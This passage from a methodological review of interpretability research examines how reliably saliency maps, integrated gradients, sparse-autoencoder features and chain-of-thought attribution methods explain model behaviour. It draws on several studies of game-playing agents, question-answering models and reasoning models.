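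### An ideal map

Poor maps could explain many of these disappointing results. *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development* (Im, Andreas and Zhou, 2023) therefore included an "oracle" map, artificial highlighting drawn by simple rules so that its pattern usually revealed the correct response. The participants had experience with machine learning.

In one task, which resembles a before-and-after comparison, participants compared two models for detecting buses and trains. One model had learned from images of cars, vans and trucks wrongly labeled as buses and trains. After seeing 32 examples, participants chose the model they thought more likely to be right about each of 12 new images. In the other task, they predicted whether blurring part of an image would change a model's decision. The table shows average accuracy when the maps accompanied both the examples and the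 test questions.

| Highlighting | Choosing between models | Predicting the effect of blurring |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 56.9% |
| SmoothGrad | 48.9% | 63.3% |
| GradCAM | 66.7% | 58.3% |
| Oracle | 75.6% | 68.1% |

No map made a statistically significant difference. The study was small, with a margin of roughly 10 points on each figure, so the oracle map may have helped somewhat. Even with the oracle map, which nearly gives away the answer, people were wrong about a quarter of the time in one task and a third in the other. Their descriptions of what it meant also varied widely.

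The maps changed what people noticed. With the oracle map, 41.7% of participants mentioned that one of the two models reacted to cars and other vehicles, compared with 16.7% without a map. But they could also hide a simple pattern. In the blurring task, 83.3% of participants without maps noticed that blurring made no difference when the model had found no bus or train in the original image, but only 12.5% of those with SmoothGrad or GradCAM maps mentioned it. Im, Andreas and Zhou suggest that people with maps may have concentrated on individual images and missed what the images had in common.

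### Bar charts, blind reading and written predictions

Changing the display removes some of the distortions. In the experiment with 60 participants, Schuff and colleagues also tried bar charts, which show each score as a bar separate from the word, and this removed the effect of word length. Adjusting the colors to cancel the biases they had measured earlier removed the effect of display order but introduced a different word-length bias. Most other distortions remained under both displays. People gave lower ratings overall with bars than with colors, so a comparison of two models should use the same display for both.

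There is only indirect evidence that blind reading, in which readers don't know which map came from which model, reduces confirmation bias. Pafla and colleagues told all participants that the highlights came from an AI system, so that a preference for human work could not affect the ratings. They did not test whether hiding the source made readings more accurate, and none of these experiments tested blind reading of maps from before and after training.

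A blind test would be easy to run. Readers could see both models' maps for each of 20 prompts, in random order, and say which came from the retrained model. Both maps would be for the same target output, and the models' own answers would be hidden. Someone guessing would get 15 or more right only about 2% of the time. A high score would show that the maps differ consistently and visibly. To test a particular description, such as "draws on a wider range of words", readers would have to rate each map for that property before learning which model it came from. A program could test a property this simple without readers, by counting how many words make up, say, half of the total score.

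When the description does require judgment, several people should read the maps independently, and the researcher should report how far they agree. A common measure is Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases on which two raters agree, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. Pafla and colleagues used kappa for written explanations, which two raters sorted into four types. The raters agreed on 86.6% of the 82 explanations, but kappa was only 0.71 because most explanations belonged to one type, and chance agreement would have been about 54%. High agreement shows that other people can apply the description, but not that it is true, since two readers who both expect "kill" to matter may both overrate it.

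Readers who write down their predictions beforehand have less freedom to invent an explanation afterwards. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019) found that researchers studying game-playing agents often interpreted saliency maps in ways that no experiment could refute. A researcher studying false refusals could instead predict, before seeing any maps, that the score of "kill" will fall relative to "process" in at least 15 of 20 prompts. These experiments did not test whether written predictions make readers more accurate. Arora and colleagues came closest by letting participants test every guess immediately by editing the review, but the highlights for BERT still did not help them with new reviews.

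## From important words to a claim about reasoning

Even a saliency map that is accurate, typical of the model and correctly read can fit several accounts of how the model uses the highlighted words. Suppose a customer-service model grants a refund when a message contains "late" or "broken", and further training makes it require both words. The model now refuses customers who wrote only one of them, but the integrated-gradients map for a message with both can stay exactly the same, as the earlier two-word example showed.

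### One map, several rules

Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ equal 1 when "late" and "broken" are present and 0 when they are absent, with a baseline of zero. The stricter rule can be written as the product $x_1 x_2$. Along the path from the baseline both words have the strength $\alpha$, so the gradient for each word is also $\alpha$, and each word's score is

$$\int_0^1 \alpha \, d\alpha = 0.5$$

The looser rule, $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$, also gives each word 0.5, as calculated earlier. So does a rule under which each word independently adds half a point.

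Four runs of the model are enough to tell these rules apart: one with both words, one with each word alone, and one with neither. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Distributing Synergy Functions*, combine the four outputs into a measure of interaction:

$$I = F(1,1) - F(1,0) - F(0,1) + F(0,0)$$

The result is 1 if both words are needed, −1 if either word is enough, because the second then adds nothing, and 0 if each word contributes independently. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that, under a few modest assumptions, there is only one complete way to divide a model's output among single inputs, pairs and larger groups. The formula used here is the one that method gives for a pair.

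A map can also change while the model treats every prompt as it did before. Consider the rule

$$H_k(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + x_2 - x_1 x_2^k$$

where $k$ is a positive whole number. The output is 0 if both words are absent and 1 if at least one is present, whatever $k$ is. Every version therefore grants refunds to the same customers as the "either word" rule. But the integrated-gradients scores depend on $k$:

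$$a_1 = \int_0^1 (1 - \alpha^k)\, d\alpha = \frac{k}{k+1}, \qquad a_2 = \int_0^1 (1 - k\alpha^k)\, d\alpha = \frac{1}{k+1}$$

The scores for "late" and "broken" are 0.5 and 0.5 for $k = 1$, but 0.75 and 0.25 for $k = 3$. If training moved the model from $k = 1$ to $k = 3$, "late" would turn darker and "broken" would fade, and a reader might conclude that the model now gives more weight to delays. But the two versions treat every message a customer could write the same way. They differ only when a word is partly present, for example when its embedding is halfway to zero, and the path from the baseline passes through such inputs.

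Lundstrom and Razaviyayn consider this sensitivity to the exponent an advantage. For the function $x_1^{100} x_2$, integrated gradients assign 100/101 of the total to the first input. Shapley values, which SHAP estimates, give each input half, which Lundstrom and Razaviyayn call "intuitively incorrect". Their preference makes sense for an input like pixel brightness, which varies continuously. But a word is either in the prompt or not, so Shapley values seem safer for words. They average the effect of adding a word over every possible order, so they never use a half-present word, and they give 0.5 and 0.5 for every $k$. However, they also give 0.5 and 0.5 when both words are needed, so they can't reveal the change in the refund policy either.

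A score of zero can be just as ambiguous. Suppose the output is 1 only when exactly one of two words is present, as when two negations cancel out. When both words are present, integrated gradients and Shapley values are zero for each, although deleting either one changes the output from 0 to 1. Bilodeau and colleagues criticize a study of clinical trials for taking Shapley values near zero as a sign that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the results.

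| Rule | Integrated gradients | Shapley values | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both words needed | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 |
| Each word adds half | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 |
| Either word enough | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | −1 |
| Either word enough, $H_k$ with $k = 3$ | 0.75 and 0.25 | 0.5 and 0.5 | −1 |
| Exactly one word | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | −2 |

These calculations prove that the inference from map to rule can fail, but they do not show that it often fails in trained models. Researchers also cannot simply measure every interaction, because a prompt of 200 tokens contains 19,900 pairs and many more groups of three. They need a hypothesis about which words the model combines and how, and a saliency map is a reasonable place to look for one.

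### Claims about game-playing agents

The best record of how researchers get from saliency maps to explanations comes from work on agents trained to play Atari games. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen examined 90 papers and found 46 claims, in 11 of them, that used saliency maps as evidence about an agent's behavior. In all 46, researchers took the highlighted areas to be what the agent was focusing on, and in 40 they also explained what the agent was doing. Only 3 claims came with additional or more direct experimental evidence.

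Two of those three experiments altered the game. Researchers who suspected that an agent had memorized its route in Ms. Pac-Man put an extra pellet beside the route, and the agent went past without eating it. They also turned a triangular formation of ships in Space Invaders upside down. The agent kept shooting from the left, as before, and failed to clear the ships. The third experiment used Seaquest, in which a submarine has to surface for oxygen. Visualizations suggested that the agent had not learned this, and when the researchers ran the game several more times, the agent mostly died of suffocation.

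Many of the other claims were hard to test as written. In one, the agent had seen a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy. In another, a racing agent "celebrates in advance" when it is about to reach its goal. Atrey and colleagues point out that it is unclear what experiment could refute a claim about misunderstanding. They recommend stating every such claim in a fixed form:

*{Concepts X} are salient, so the agent has learned {representation R}, resulting in {behavior B}.*

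X names things on the screen, such as bricks or enemies. R is what the agent has supposedly learned about them, and B is a behavior an observer can check. The form separates what the map shows (X) from the interpretation (R), and it requires the claim to include a behavior that might not appear.

Atrey and colleagues tested three claims of this form. They used a version of the Atari games that let them move objects and change the score directly, so the game drew every altered image, whereas saliency methods use blurred or masked images.

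In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. Agents often open a tunnel through the wall, and saliency maps can highlight the tunnel. Atrey and colleagues tested whether this means the agent has learned to recognize a partly finished tunnel and steer the ball toward it. If so, they reasoned, the tunnel should stay highlighted wherever it is. They shifted the bricks sideways and found that the highlighting weakened when the tunnel moved left and strengthened when it moved right. It also changed when they mirrored the whole scene, including the ball and paddle. They concluded that the highlighting depended heavily on location, so the original map was not evidence of a general ability to aim at tunnels.

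This experiment doesn't rule out that the agent aims at tunnels, because it measured the highlighting, not where the agent sent the ball. The rule $H_k$ shows that scores can change while behavior stays the same. Tracking the paddle after each shift would have tested the behavior.

The other two tests used Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man. In its saliency maps, the displayed score was often as bright as the player's own figure, so perhaps the agent used the score to keep its place on a memorized route. Atrey and colleagues reset the displayed score to zero at intervals, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or made it count down from 3,000. All four changes affected how many points the agent actually earned over 1,000 time steps, typically because it died early. The agent therefore depended on the display, but the score's brightness in the saliency maps followed almost the same course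 as in the unaltered game.

For maps made by masking whole objects, the four correlations between the change in points and the change in brightness ranged from 0.04 to 0.27. Atrey and colleagues describe three of the four as insignificant, though their table lists three as significant. The discrepancy makes little difference to the conclusion, since even the largest correlation accounts for less than 8% of the variation. Like the refund model, the agent behaved differently while its map stayed nearly the same.

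Atrey and colleagues had also noticed that enemies close to the player tended to look brighter, as if the agent were watching for nearby threats. Over 1,000 frames, they compared each enemy's brightness with its distance from the player, and then moved the enemies. The table gives the range of correlations for the five enemies, where a negative number means closer enemies were brighter.

| Type of map | Ordinary play | After moving the enemies |
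|---|---|---|
| Masking objects | −0.30 to 0.12 | −0.06 to 0.04 |
| Blurring regions | −0.32 to −0.19 | −0.13 to 0.13 |

The researchers conclude that there is no substantial relationship between how close an enemy is and how bright it appears on the maps. On the blurring maps, all five enemies were somewhat brighter when closer during ordinary play. The researchers needed to move the enemies because anyone who only watched would have found modest support for the claim. After they did, only one of the five still showed a significant relationship, and it was weak.

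They recommend using saliency maps as an exploratory tool, not an explanatory one. Their experiments covered two games and one type of agent, which they chose arbitrarily, so the results do not show how often such claims are wrong. The survey is broader and shows how rarely researchers checked the claims they made.

Atrey and colleagues also classify the changes an experimenter can make, and their categories apply to text as well. Some changes only distort the input, such as setting a word's embedding to zero. Others alter the situation but preserve the concept in question, such as replacing "movie" with "film". A third group alters the concept along with other things. For example, deleting "not" reverses a sentence's meaning but also shortens it, so the model may react to either change.

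### Predicting answers to altered questions

*Connecting Attributions and QA Model Behavior on Realistic Counterfactuals* (Ye, Nair and Durrett, 2021) reports a similar test on a language model that answers questions about short passages. One question asked whether two films were both documentaries, and the model correctly answered yes. Integrated gradients highlighted the word "documentary" in the description of each film, so a reader would assume that the model had compared the two words. But when the researchers replaced one or both with "romance", the model still answered yes every time.

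To find out how often attributions mislead in this way, they chose 50 yes/no comparison questions and wrote three altered versions of the passage for each. They added up the attribution scores of the words being compared, such as "French" and "German" in a question about two astronauts. If the total was above a cutoff, they predicted that changing these words would change the model's answer in at least one version. The prediction used only the scores from the original passage.

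They ran two more tests of this kind. One used 50 two-part questions, such as what the father of a certain goalkeeper was voted to be in 1992. The researchers added a sentence about someone else that answered only the main part of the question, and used the scores to predict whether it would mislead the model. The other used 276 passages to which earlier researchers had added misleading sentences. The table shows how often the predictions were right.

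| Basis for the prediction | Comparisons | Two-part questions | Misleading sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always predicting the more common outcome | 52% | 56% | 52% |
| The model's confidence | 64% | 66% | 58% |
| Integrated gradients | 72% | 72% | 62% |
| LIME | 72% | 74% | 68% |
| SHAP | 72% | 76% | 66% |
| Archipelago (pairs of words) | 56% | 62% | 59% |
| Layer-wise attention attribution (pairs of words) | 84% | 78% | 70% |

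Token attributions clearly contain some information about what the model will do, but on the comparison questions, predictions from the three token methods in the table were wrong more than a quarter of the time. This understates the methods' error, because the researchers set each method's cutoff to maximize accuracy on the same questions, and a reader looking at a single colored passage has no such cutoff.

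The most accurate method scores pairs of tokens. It adapts integrated gradients to the attention links between tokens, scaling the links in one layer at a time from zero to their real values. Ye, Nair and Durrett developed it themselves, so an independent test would be useful. Its lead on comparisons is plausible, though, because a model has to combine words to compare two things, and separate word scores leave out the combinations.

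Scoring pairs isn't enough, however. Archipelago also measures interactions, yet it did little better than always predicting the more common outcome. It masks almost everything except the words it is testing, and Ye, Nair and Durrett note that what remains of a passage and question may be nonsense. A researcher who uses the four-run formula on a language model should therefore keep the rest of the prompt and replace the two words with realistic alternatives.

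The researchers also found changes that none of the methods could anticipate. Rearranging a passage's paragraphs often changed the model's answer, probably because the model had learned that answers tend to come early. No particular word is responsible for this habit, so a map has no word to highlight.

### Habits that hide the evidence

A model's habits can also make the most informative part of a prompt look unimportant. To test attribution methods, Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues built tasks in which one example settles the rule. In one task, "aa" becomes "aaaa" and "hh" becomes "hhhh", so the rule could be to add two letters or to double them. Then "vvv" becomes "vvvvv", which rules out doubling. A model that gets the next item right seems to have used that example, so a good attribution method should give it the highest score.

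Even erasure often failed to rank the deciding example first. To find out why, the researchers removed that example and recorded how often Gemma 2 2B still gave the right answer. In the first task below, the rule was to copy either the character in a certain position or the character that differed from the rest. In the third, the answer depended on either the verb's form or whether the first word was "the".

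| Task | Accuracy without the deciding example, by correct rule | Erasure ranks the deciding example first |
|---|---|---|
| Position or odd one out | 98.0% / 0.5% | 56.0% |
| Add or multiply | 34.5% / 65.5% | 92.2% |
| Verb form or first word | 98.0% / 2.0% | 50.0% |

In the first and third tasks, the model had a strong default, almost always following the first rule when the evidence was ambiguous. If that rule was also correct, deleting the deciding example did not change the answer, so erasure gave the example little or no credit. The default was correct in half of the prompts, which fits a success rate of about 50%. Where the default was weaker, as in the adding task, erasure nearly always identified the example. This explanation is incomplete, because in a fourth task the default was also fairly weak (68.5% and 31.5%), yet erasure succeeded only 51% of the time.

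This matters for comparisons of models before and after training. If fine-tuning makes a model favor adding over doubling from the outset, the deciding example will lose most of its score on prompts where adding is correct. The model will then appear to have stopped using evidence, even though it might follow contrary evidence as readily as before. Only prompts where the deciding example supports doubling could test this.

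Integrated gradients performed worst of the gradient methods on all six tasks, and the researchers suggest a reason similar to $H_k$. For a single word such as "excellent", the path from the baseline might pass through something like "okay" and "good". But a set of examples partway along its path may no longer describe the same task, or any task, so the gradients there may have little to do with how the model solves the real one.

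The researchers fine-tuned the models on each task and analyzed only correct answers. Even under these favorable conditions, three of the six tasks had no method that worked well.

### Features that look like reasoning

Sometimes the highest scores fall on tokens with no meaning to interpret. In Im and colleagues' maps, 29.5% of the indents (runs of four spaces) in Gemma's responses had scores in the top 5%. The scores were fairly accurate. Across the positions tested in each response, their median correlation with the effect of removing the add-on module's edit at that position was 0.58 for Gemma and 0.68 for the DeepSeek model. But an accurate score for a blank space doesn't explain what information the model keeps there, so Im and colleagues also tested their hypothesis with activation patching.

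Researchers may be tempted to skip that test for ordinary words, because the word itself suggests an explanation. They face the same temptation when they look for reasoning inside the model. They often use a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that represents the model's internal state as a combination of a few active "features" out of many thousands. If a feature is much more active on step-by-step solutions than on ordinary text, they may label it a reasoning feature. But step-by-step solutions also contain more phrases like "wait" and "let's", so a feature that only detects such phrases would show the same difference in activity.

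Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, checked how often this happens. For each combination of model, layer and reasoning dataset, they took the 100 features that best separated reasoning from ordinary web text. They then inserted a few of the words most strongly associated with each feature into passages that contained no reasoning. In their main experiments, which covered 14 combinations, between 45% and 90% of the features became significantly more active.

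That range includes small effects. Inserted words had a large effect on between 23% and 66% of features, which is still a lot for features that supposedly detect reasoning. The results also varied widely between layers of the same model. On the same math problems, inserted words had a large effect on 54 of the 100 features at layer 17 of Gemma 3 12B but only 23 at layer 22.

The remaining features might have been genuine reasoning features, so Ma and colleagues used Gemini 3 Pro to test 248 of them. For each feature, Gemini proposed what the feature detected, then wrote non-reasoning text that should activate it and paraphrases of real reasoning that should not. None of the features passed. Many responded to openings like "Let's break down" or formal phrases like "The problem asks".

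Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their standard was strict. Gemini had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples, and it also made the final judgment. Such a persistent search would probably find exceptions to many ordinary labels too, so failing this test doesn't prove that a feature is unrelated to reasoning. Ma and colleagues add that a model might spread its reasoning over many features, in which case no single feature would pass. The word-insertion results, which don't depend on Gemini, are enough to show that a difference in activity between two kinds of text is weak evidence for the label "reasoning".

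If token attributions for a retrained model give high scores to "therefore" and "because", someone might report that the model now follows the logic of an argument. A researcher could test this by adding those words to a text with no argument in it, and removing them from a sound argument without changing its steps, to see whether the model responds to the logic or only to the words.

### Rewriting a loose claim as a prediction

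Leavitt and Morcos encourage researchers to start from intuition, provided they turn it into a falsifiable hypothesis. According to *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026), such a hypothesis needs a stable unit to intervene on, a predictable effect, and clear criteria for success or failure. The paper argues that this standard is still hard to meet with current causal methods for studying a model's internals. Claims about input text can meet it more easily, because anyone can change a word and run the model again.

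Take the claim that the retrained model in the "sweeney" example better grasps the meaning of the text. As it stands, no particular answer from the model would contradict it. In the form that Atrey and colleagues recommend, it could read:

*The words "we are flying low" are salient, so the model has learned to compare what the two sentences mean, resulting in a different label when the second sentence no longer follows from the first.*

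The original pair is "sweeney we are flying low" and "we are flying low to the ground", and the second sentence more or less follows from the first. Changing the second sentence to "we are flying low on fuel" keeps the shared words "we are flying low", but the sentence no longer follows, because an aircraft near the ground may have plenty of fuel. A model that compares meanings should switch its label from "follows" to "neither", but one that only counts shared words should not, because the count is the same.

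A second alteration tests whether the model changes its label whenever the ending changes. The altered sentence, "We are flying low near the ground," still follows from the first sentence, so the label should stay the same.

Since the claim is about an improvement, the prediction has to include the original model and more than one pair. A researcher could write 100 pairs on which both models correctly answer "follows", and prepare both kinds of altered ending for each. The researcher might predict that the retrained model will switch to "neither" on at least 20 more of the "on fuel" versions than the original model does, but on no more of the "near the ground" versions. If either part of the prediction is wrong, the claim fails this test, even if the color is spread evenly.

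## Attributions across written chains of thought

In the "sweeney" example, the model reads two sentences and gives one label, so there is only one output to explain. A reasoning model may write hundreds or thousands of tokens before it answers, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. The prompt then affects the answer partly through text the model wrote, and two runs on the same prompt rarely produce the same text.

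### Choosing what to explain

Suppose someone asks a model how long a 40-minute train trip will take after a new line cuts it by 25%. The model writes "That saves 10 minutes" and then answers "30". If a researcher deletes "25%" from the prompt but keeps the model's written sentence, the model can still subtract 10 from 40, so "25%" may get a score near zero. If the model has to rewrite its reasoning without "25%", it can't work out the saving. That score is correct for the last step, but it doesn't mean that the model ignored the percentage.

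*Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* (Pan, Liu et al., 2026) measured this effect in Qwen3 8B. The model had to find several facts scattered through a long text, and it answered correctly both with and without written reasoning. When it reasoned first, the share of the answer's attribution that fell on the model's own text rose from about 80% to over 90%. When the researchers ranked only the prompt tokens, the top 10% contained 26% of the tokens needed for the answer without reasoning, but only 9% with it. Hiding the reasoning text in the figure therefore doesn't solve the problem, because the ranking of the prompt tokens also becomes less informative.

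The choice of target determines which question the attributions answer.

| What the researcher scores | What the attributions describe |
|---|---|
| The answer, keeping the reasoning text | What the model uses when it writes the answer |
| The answer, following influence back through the reasoning text | An estimate of how much each part of the prompt matters overall |
| The whole stored response | What makes the entire text probable, including its wording |
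| One step of the reasoning | What that step depends on |
| The answer, after the model writes new reasoning | The full effect of a change to the prompt |

Using the whole response as the target is convenient because the score for "25%" then includes its effect on the probability of "10". But the answer may contribute little to a word's score. For example, if masking a word lowers the log probability of the answer by 2 and that of each of 299 other tokens by 0.1, the answer accounts for only 6% of the word's score. A word can score highly just because the response quotes it. *DeltaTrace* allows any span of the response as the target, and its tests use the answer alone for some tasks and the full response for others.

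Scoring the answer alone is possible only when the answer is in an identifiable place. *How Does Reasoning Flow?* (2026) describes a method that follows attention toward the answer, and acknowledges that the method currently assumes the answer can be located. Open-ended responses, such as advice about a headache, often have no identifiable place where the answer appears.

### Falling scores in an early experiment

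In *Analyzing Chain-of-Thought Prompting in Large Language Models via Gradient-based Feature Attributions*, Wu, Shen and colleagues (2023) tested whether written reasoning increases the influence of the important words in a question. Their main model was the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. They used 50 questions from each of four datasets, covering film reviews, coin flips, school math and common sense. Each prompt began with eight worked examples. The standard examples gave only the answers, while the chain-of-thought examples gave a brief explanation first, to prompt the model to do the same.

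The researchers marked the words in each question that a person would need to answer it, such as the numbers in a math problem, and expected them to score higher when the model reasoned. They used gradient times input and the size of the gradient, each with and without a contrasting answer. With all four measures, the average score of the marked words fell on every dataset, even the film reviews, where reasoning raised accuracy from 50% to 64%.

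Wu and colleagues suggest that the scores were diluted because the examples and explanations add tokens, and the model has to spread its attention over more of them. This is plausible, but adding tokens necessarily lowers the average score only if the scores are shares of a fixed total, and raw gradient scores are not. The train example suggests another cause. Wu and colleagues attributed the final answer token with the written explanation in place, so their scores may have missed much of the influence that a word had through the explanation. A control with equally long but irrelevant explanations would help separate the effect of length from the effect of reasoning.

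The marked words' scores did vary less when the model reasoned, both when Wu and colleagues reworded the math and coin questions and when they ran five questions from each dataset 20 times with random sampling. But smaller scores usually vary less. If rewording moves a score from 4 to 8 without reasoning and from 1 to 2 with it, the change is smaller with reasoning, but the score doubles in both cases. Wu and colleagues compare raw scores, so dividing the variation by the average score would be a fairer test.

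GPT-J is also too small for reasoning to improve its accuracy on most of these tasks, and the researchers acknowledge that explanations from models of this size can be nonsensical. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about models that benefit from reasoning.

### Following influence back to the prompt

Newer methods try to recover the influence that passes through the written text. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, attribute every generated token to all the tokens before it, set negative scores to zero, and scale the rest so that they add up to 1. The result is a table $A$, in which $A_{ij}$ is the share of token $i$'s attribution that goes to token $j$. The total influence, both direct and indirect, is

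$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A(I - A)^{-1}$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, $A^2$ covers routes through one intermediate token, $A^3$ covers routes through two, and so on. In the train example, suppose "10" depends equally on "40" and "25%", and "30" depends equally on "40" and "10". The direct share of "25%" in the answer is 0, but its total share is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The total share of "40" is 0.75.

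Walker and Ewetz tested this on school math problems into which they had inserted the words "Unrelated sentence." They counted how many of the necessary sentences received close to an equal share of the attribution. For Qwen3 8B, tracing raised the proportion from 23% to 43% when they built the table with erasure, but left it at 58% with integrated gradients. Across the 20 combinations of four models and five attribution methods, tracing improved the result in 17. This measure assumes that a model uses every necessary sentence about equally, which may not be true.

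The method also loses information that matters in a before-and-after comparison. Setting negative scores to zero hides the words that count against an answer. Walker and Ewetz accept this because carrying negative scores through the table makes the totals unstable. Scaling each token's scores to add up to 1 also hides any general fall in how much the model relies on its context.

Pan and colleagues first attribute the answer, then attribute the reasoning tokens, weighted by their scores, and repeat this for a few rounds. They process whole spans of text at once to save time. They estimate that integrated gradients can take more than 10 hours to explain a single 5,000-token response.

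*DeltaTrace* compares Pan and colleagues' method with its own on 48 questions that require several facts. On Qwen3 8B, the *DeltaTrace* method ranked all the necessary facts near the top for 41 questions, compared with 36 for Pan and colleagues' method and 42 for an older method. On Qwen3.5 9B, the *DeltaTrace* method did so for 46 questions and Pan and colleagues' method for 28. How well a method finds the evidence can therefore vary a great deal between models, which is a problem when comparing models.

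The number of routes that a method follows can also change the map greatly. In an example from *Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a police officer's cap is important evidence for a model's answer about a picture. When the method counts only direct influence, the cap ranks 164th among 176 regions of the image. It ranks 51st when the method follows the strongest route through the reasoning, and 2nd when the method adds up all routes. The model, the picture and the answer are the same each time. Yuan and colleagues chose this example to illustrate their method, so most changes in rank are probably smaller. But if a researcher traced influence one way in the original model and another way in the retrained model, a shift like this could look like an effect of training.

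### Which steps decide the answer

Researchers can also test which reasoning steps matter without tracing them back to the prompt. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, cut off a model's reasoning after each sentence $i$, made the model answer immediately, and recorded its confidence $p_i$ in that answer. The sentence with the largest increase in confidence, $p_i - p_{i-1}$, marks what they call the commitment boundary. For gpt-oss-20b, the largest increase was typically 4.6 times the second largest. Gemma 4 26B often reached the boundary after 13% to 23% of its reasoning tokens, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%.

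As a further test, they altered some of the numbers gpt-oss-20b had written while solving hard math problems. The table shows how often the model's answer stayed the same.

| Share of numbers altered | Before the boundary | After the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

Altering half of the later numbers changed 28% of the answers, so Scalena and colleagues' conclusion that the later steps have little to no influence on the answer is too strong. The two conditions also differ in more than which part was altered. When the researchers altered the later part, the model still had its early reasoning intact, but when they altered the early part, they removed everything after it, so no later step could correct the errors. They also left out problems that the model could solve without reasoning. Still, the result is a reason for caution when attributing an answer to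 reasoning text. A late sentence such as "So the answer is 30" may get the highest score because the model copies it, even though an earlier step determined the answer.

*Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) reports that a few sentences, typically those in which the model plans or backtracks, have an outsized influence on the rest of the reasoning. This is compatible with Scalena and colleagues' finding that models often express doubt or recheck their work after the boundary with little effect. A change of direction before the boundary can matter a great deal, and a sentence can also influence the steps that follow without changing the answer.

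Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, removed each part of the prompt and reasoning in turn and recorded how the probability of every later part changed. They used these changes to rank the parts, then tested the rankings by removing the highest-ranked parts together. On four models and five datasets, their method almost always did better than one from *Thought Anchors*. The test favors their method because it measures the same change in probability as the ranking.

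In another comparison, which is harder to dismiss, they asked language models to read the reasoning and rank the steps by importance. On school math problems, the much larger GPT-OSS-120B, given a worked example of the task, scored only 43% to 66% as high as their method. Even a capable reader apparently can't tell from the text alone which steps the model used.

Removing one part at a time can miss the importance of repeated information, and this problem is worse in reasoning text, where a model often states a result more than once. Deleting one statement may have no effect because the other remains, as in the earlier example where either of two words is enough. Wei and colleagues also tried removing pairs of parts, which improved most scores slightly.

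The prompt's influence also varied along the trace. It was high at the start, fell as the model developed its own reasoning, and often rose again between 50% and 80% of the way through. Wei and colleagues suggest that the model returns to the question to check its answer, but they haven't tested this. If retraining shortens a model's reasoning, the same sentence position may correspond to a different stage of the reasoning, so a comparison of two models should match stages as well as positions.

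### The same response under two prompts

Im and colleagues avoided the problem of differing texts by holding the response fixed. Their two prompts were identical except that one included the sentence "I think the author is in the wrong but curious what you think." The model wrote one response to each prompt. They then ran each response under both prompts and compared the next-token probabilities at every position. Because the earlier response text is the same in both runs, any difference in the probabilities comes from the added sentence.

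Their add-on module edits the model's internal state at each position, about halfway through the network, to make the predictions under one prompt match those under the other. If $z$ is the set of edits and $\ell(z)$ is the remaining gap between the two sets of predictions, the target of the attribution is

$$U(z) = \ell(0) - \ell(z)$$

Integrated gradients starts from no edits and increases them to full strength in 16 steps. A high score on a line break therefore means that the edit at that position helped close the gap, not that the line break itself influenced the answer. The module also reproduces the suggestion's effect imperfectly, closing 47.8% of the gap for the DeepSeek model.

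Besides whitespace and punctuation, some meaningful words often scored in the top 5%. In the DeepSeek model, 34.1% of the occurrences of "wrong" and 22.8% of those of "author" did. Both words appear in the question at the end of the prompt, directly after the suggestion. The model's internal states before the suggestion are the same under both prompts, so the question contains some of the first tokens that can carry information about the suggestion.

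The correlations between these scores and the effects of removing edits are based on only ten edits per response, five with the largest scores and five chosen at random. The table shows the median rank correlations for these scores and two other measures.

| Measure | Gemma | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| Size of the edit | 0.36 | 0.53 |
| RelP, another attribution method | 0.18 | 0.16 |

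Integrated gradients did better than edit size alone, but the choice of edits can raise the correlation. If the five top edits all had larger effects than the five random ones, the rank correlation would average 0.76 even if the scores were unrelated to the order within each group, because separating the two groups accounts for most of the variation in ten ranks. Correlations of 0.58 and 0.68 therefore don't show that the scores can rank edits of similar importance. Choosing edits by their integrated-gradients scores also disadvantages edit size in the comparison.

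When Im and colleagues included every token in ten responses per model, the correlation was lower. They suspect that most scores were so small that noise obscured the pattern. The weak results for RelP show that choosing extreme scores doesn't guarantee a high correlation, so integrated gradients did detect a real pattern.

The activation patching test described earlier is stronger evidence because it used the models' own internal states rather than the module's edits. Swapping only the states at whitespace had the larger effect in Gemma, closing 11.4% of the gap, while swapping only those at the question had the larger effect in DeepSeek, closing 11.3%. The experiment covered only one kind of suggestion and one kind of task, so the results could be quite different for others.

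### Information at meaningless tokens

The idea that a model might compute something useful at a dot or a line break predates these experiments. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) studied the use of filler tokens, such as rows of dots, in place of written reasoning. It reports that Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better on common benchmarks with filler than when they answered directly.

Some newer models do benefit from filler. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) put filler between a question and its answer, which raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on small systems of equations from 31% to 61%. On the task where they compared types of filler, dots, counting and the alphabet helped about equally, while scrambled sequences helped less. Filler before the question didn't help. Qwen 3 480B improved slightly on a letter puzzle but not on addition.

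Without filler, the position where DeepSeek V3 gives its answer directed up to 15.8% of its attention to the question. With filler, that share fell to 3% or 4% in the same layer. The answer position attended to the filler instead, and the filler positions attended to the question. Filler made the model's answers more accurate, but measuring only the attention from the answer position to the question would suggest that the model had begun to neglect the question. The falling scores in the GPT-J experiment may have a similar cause.

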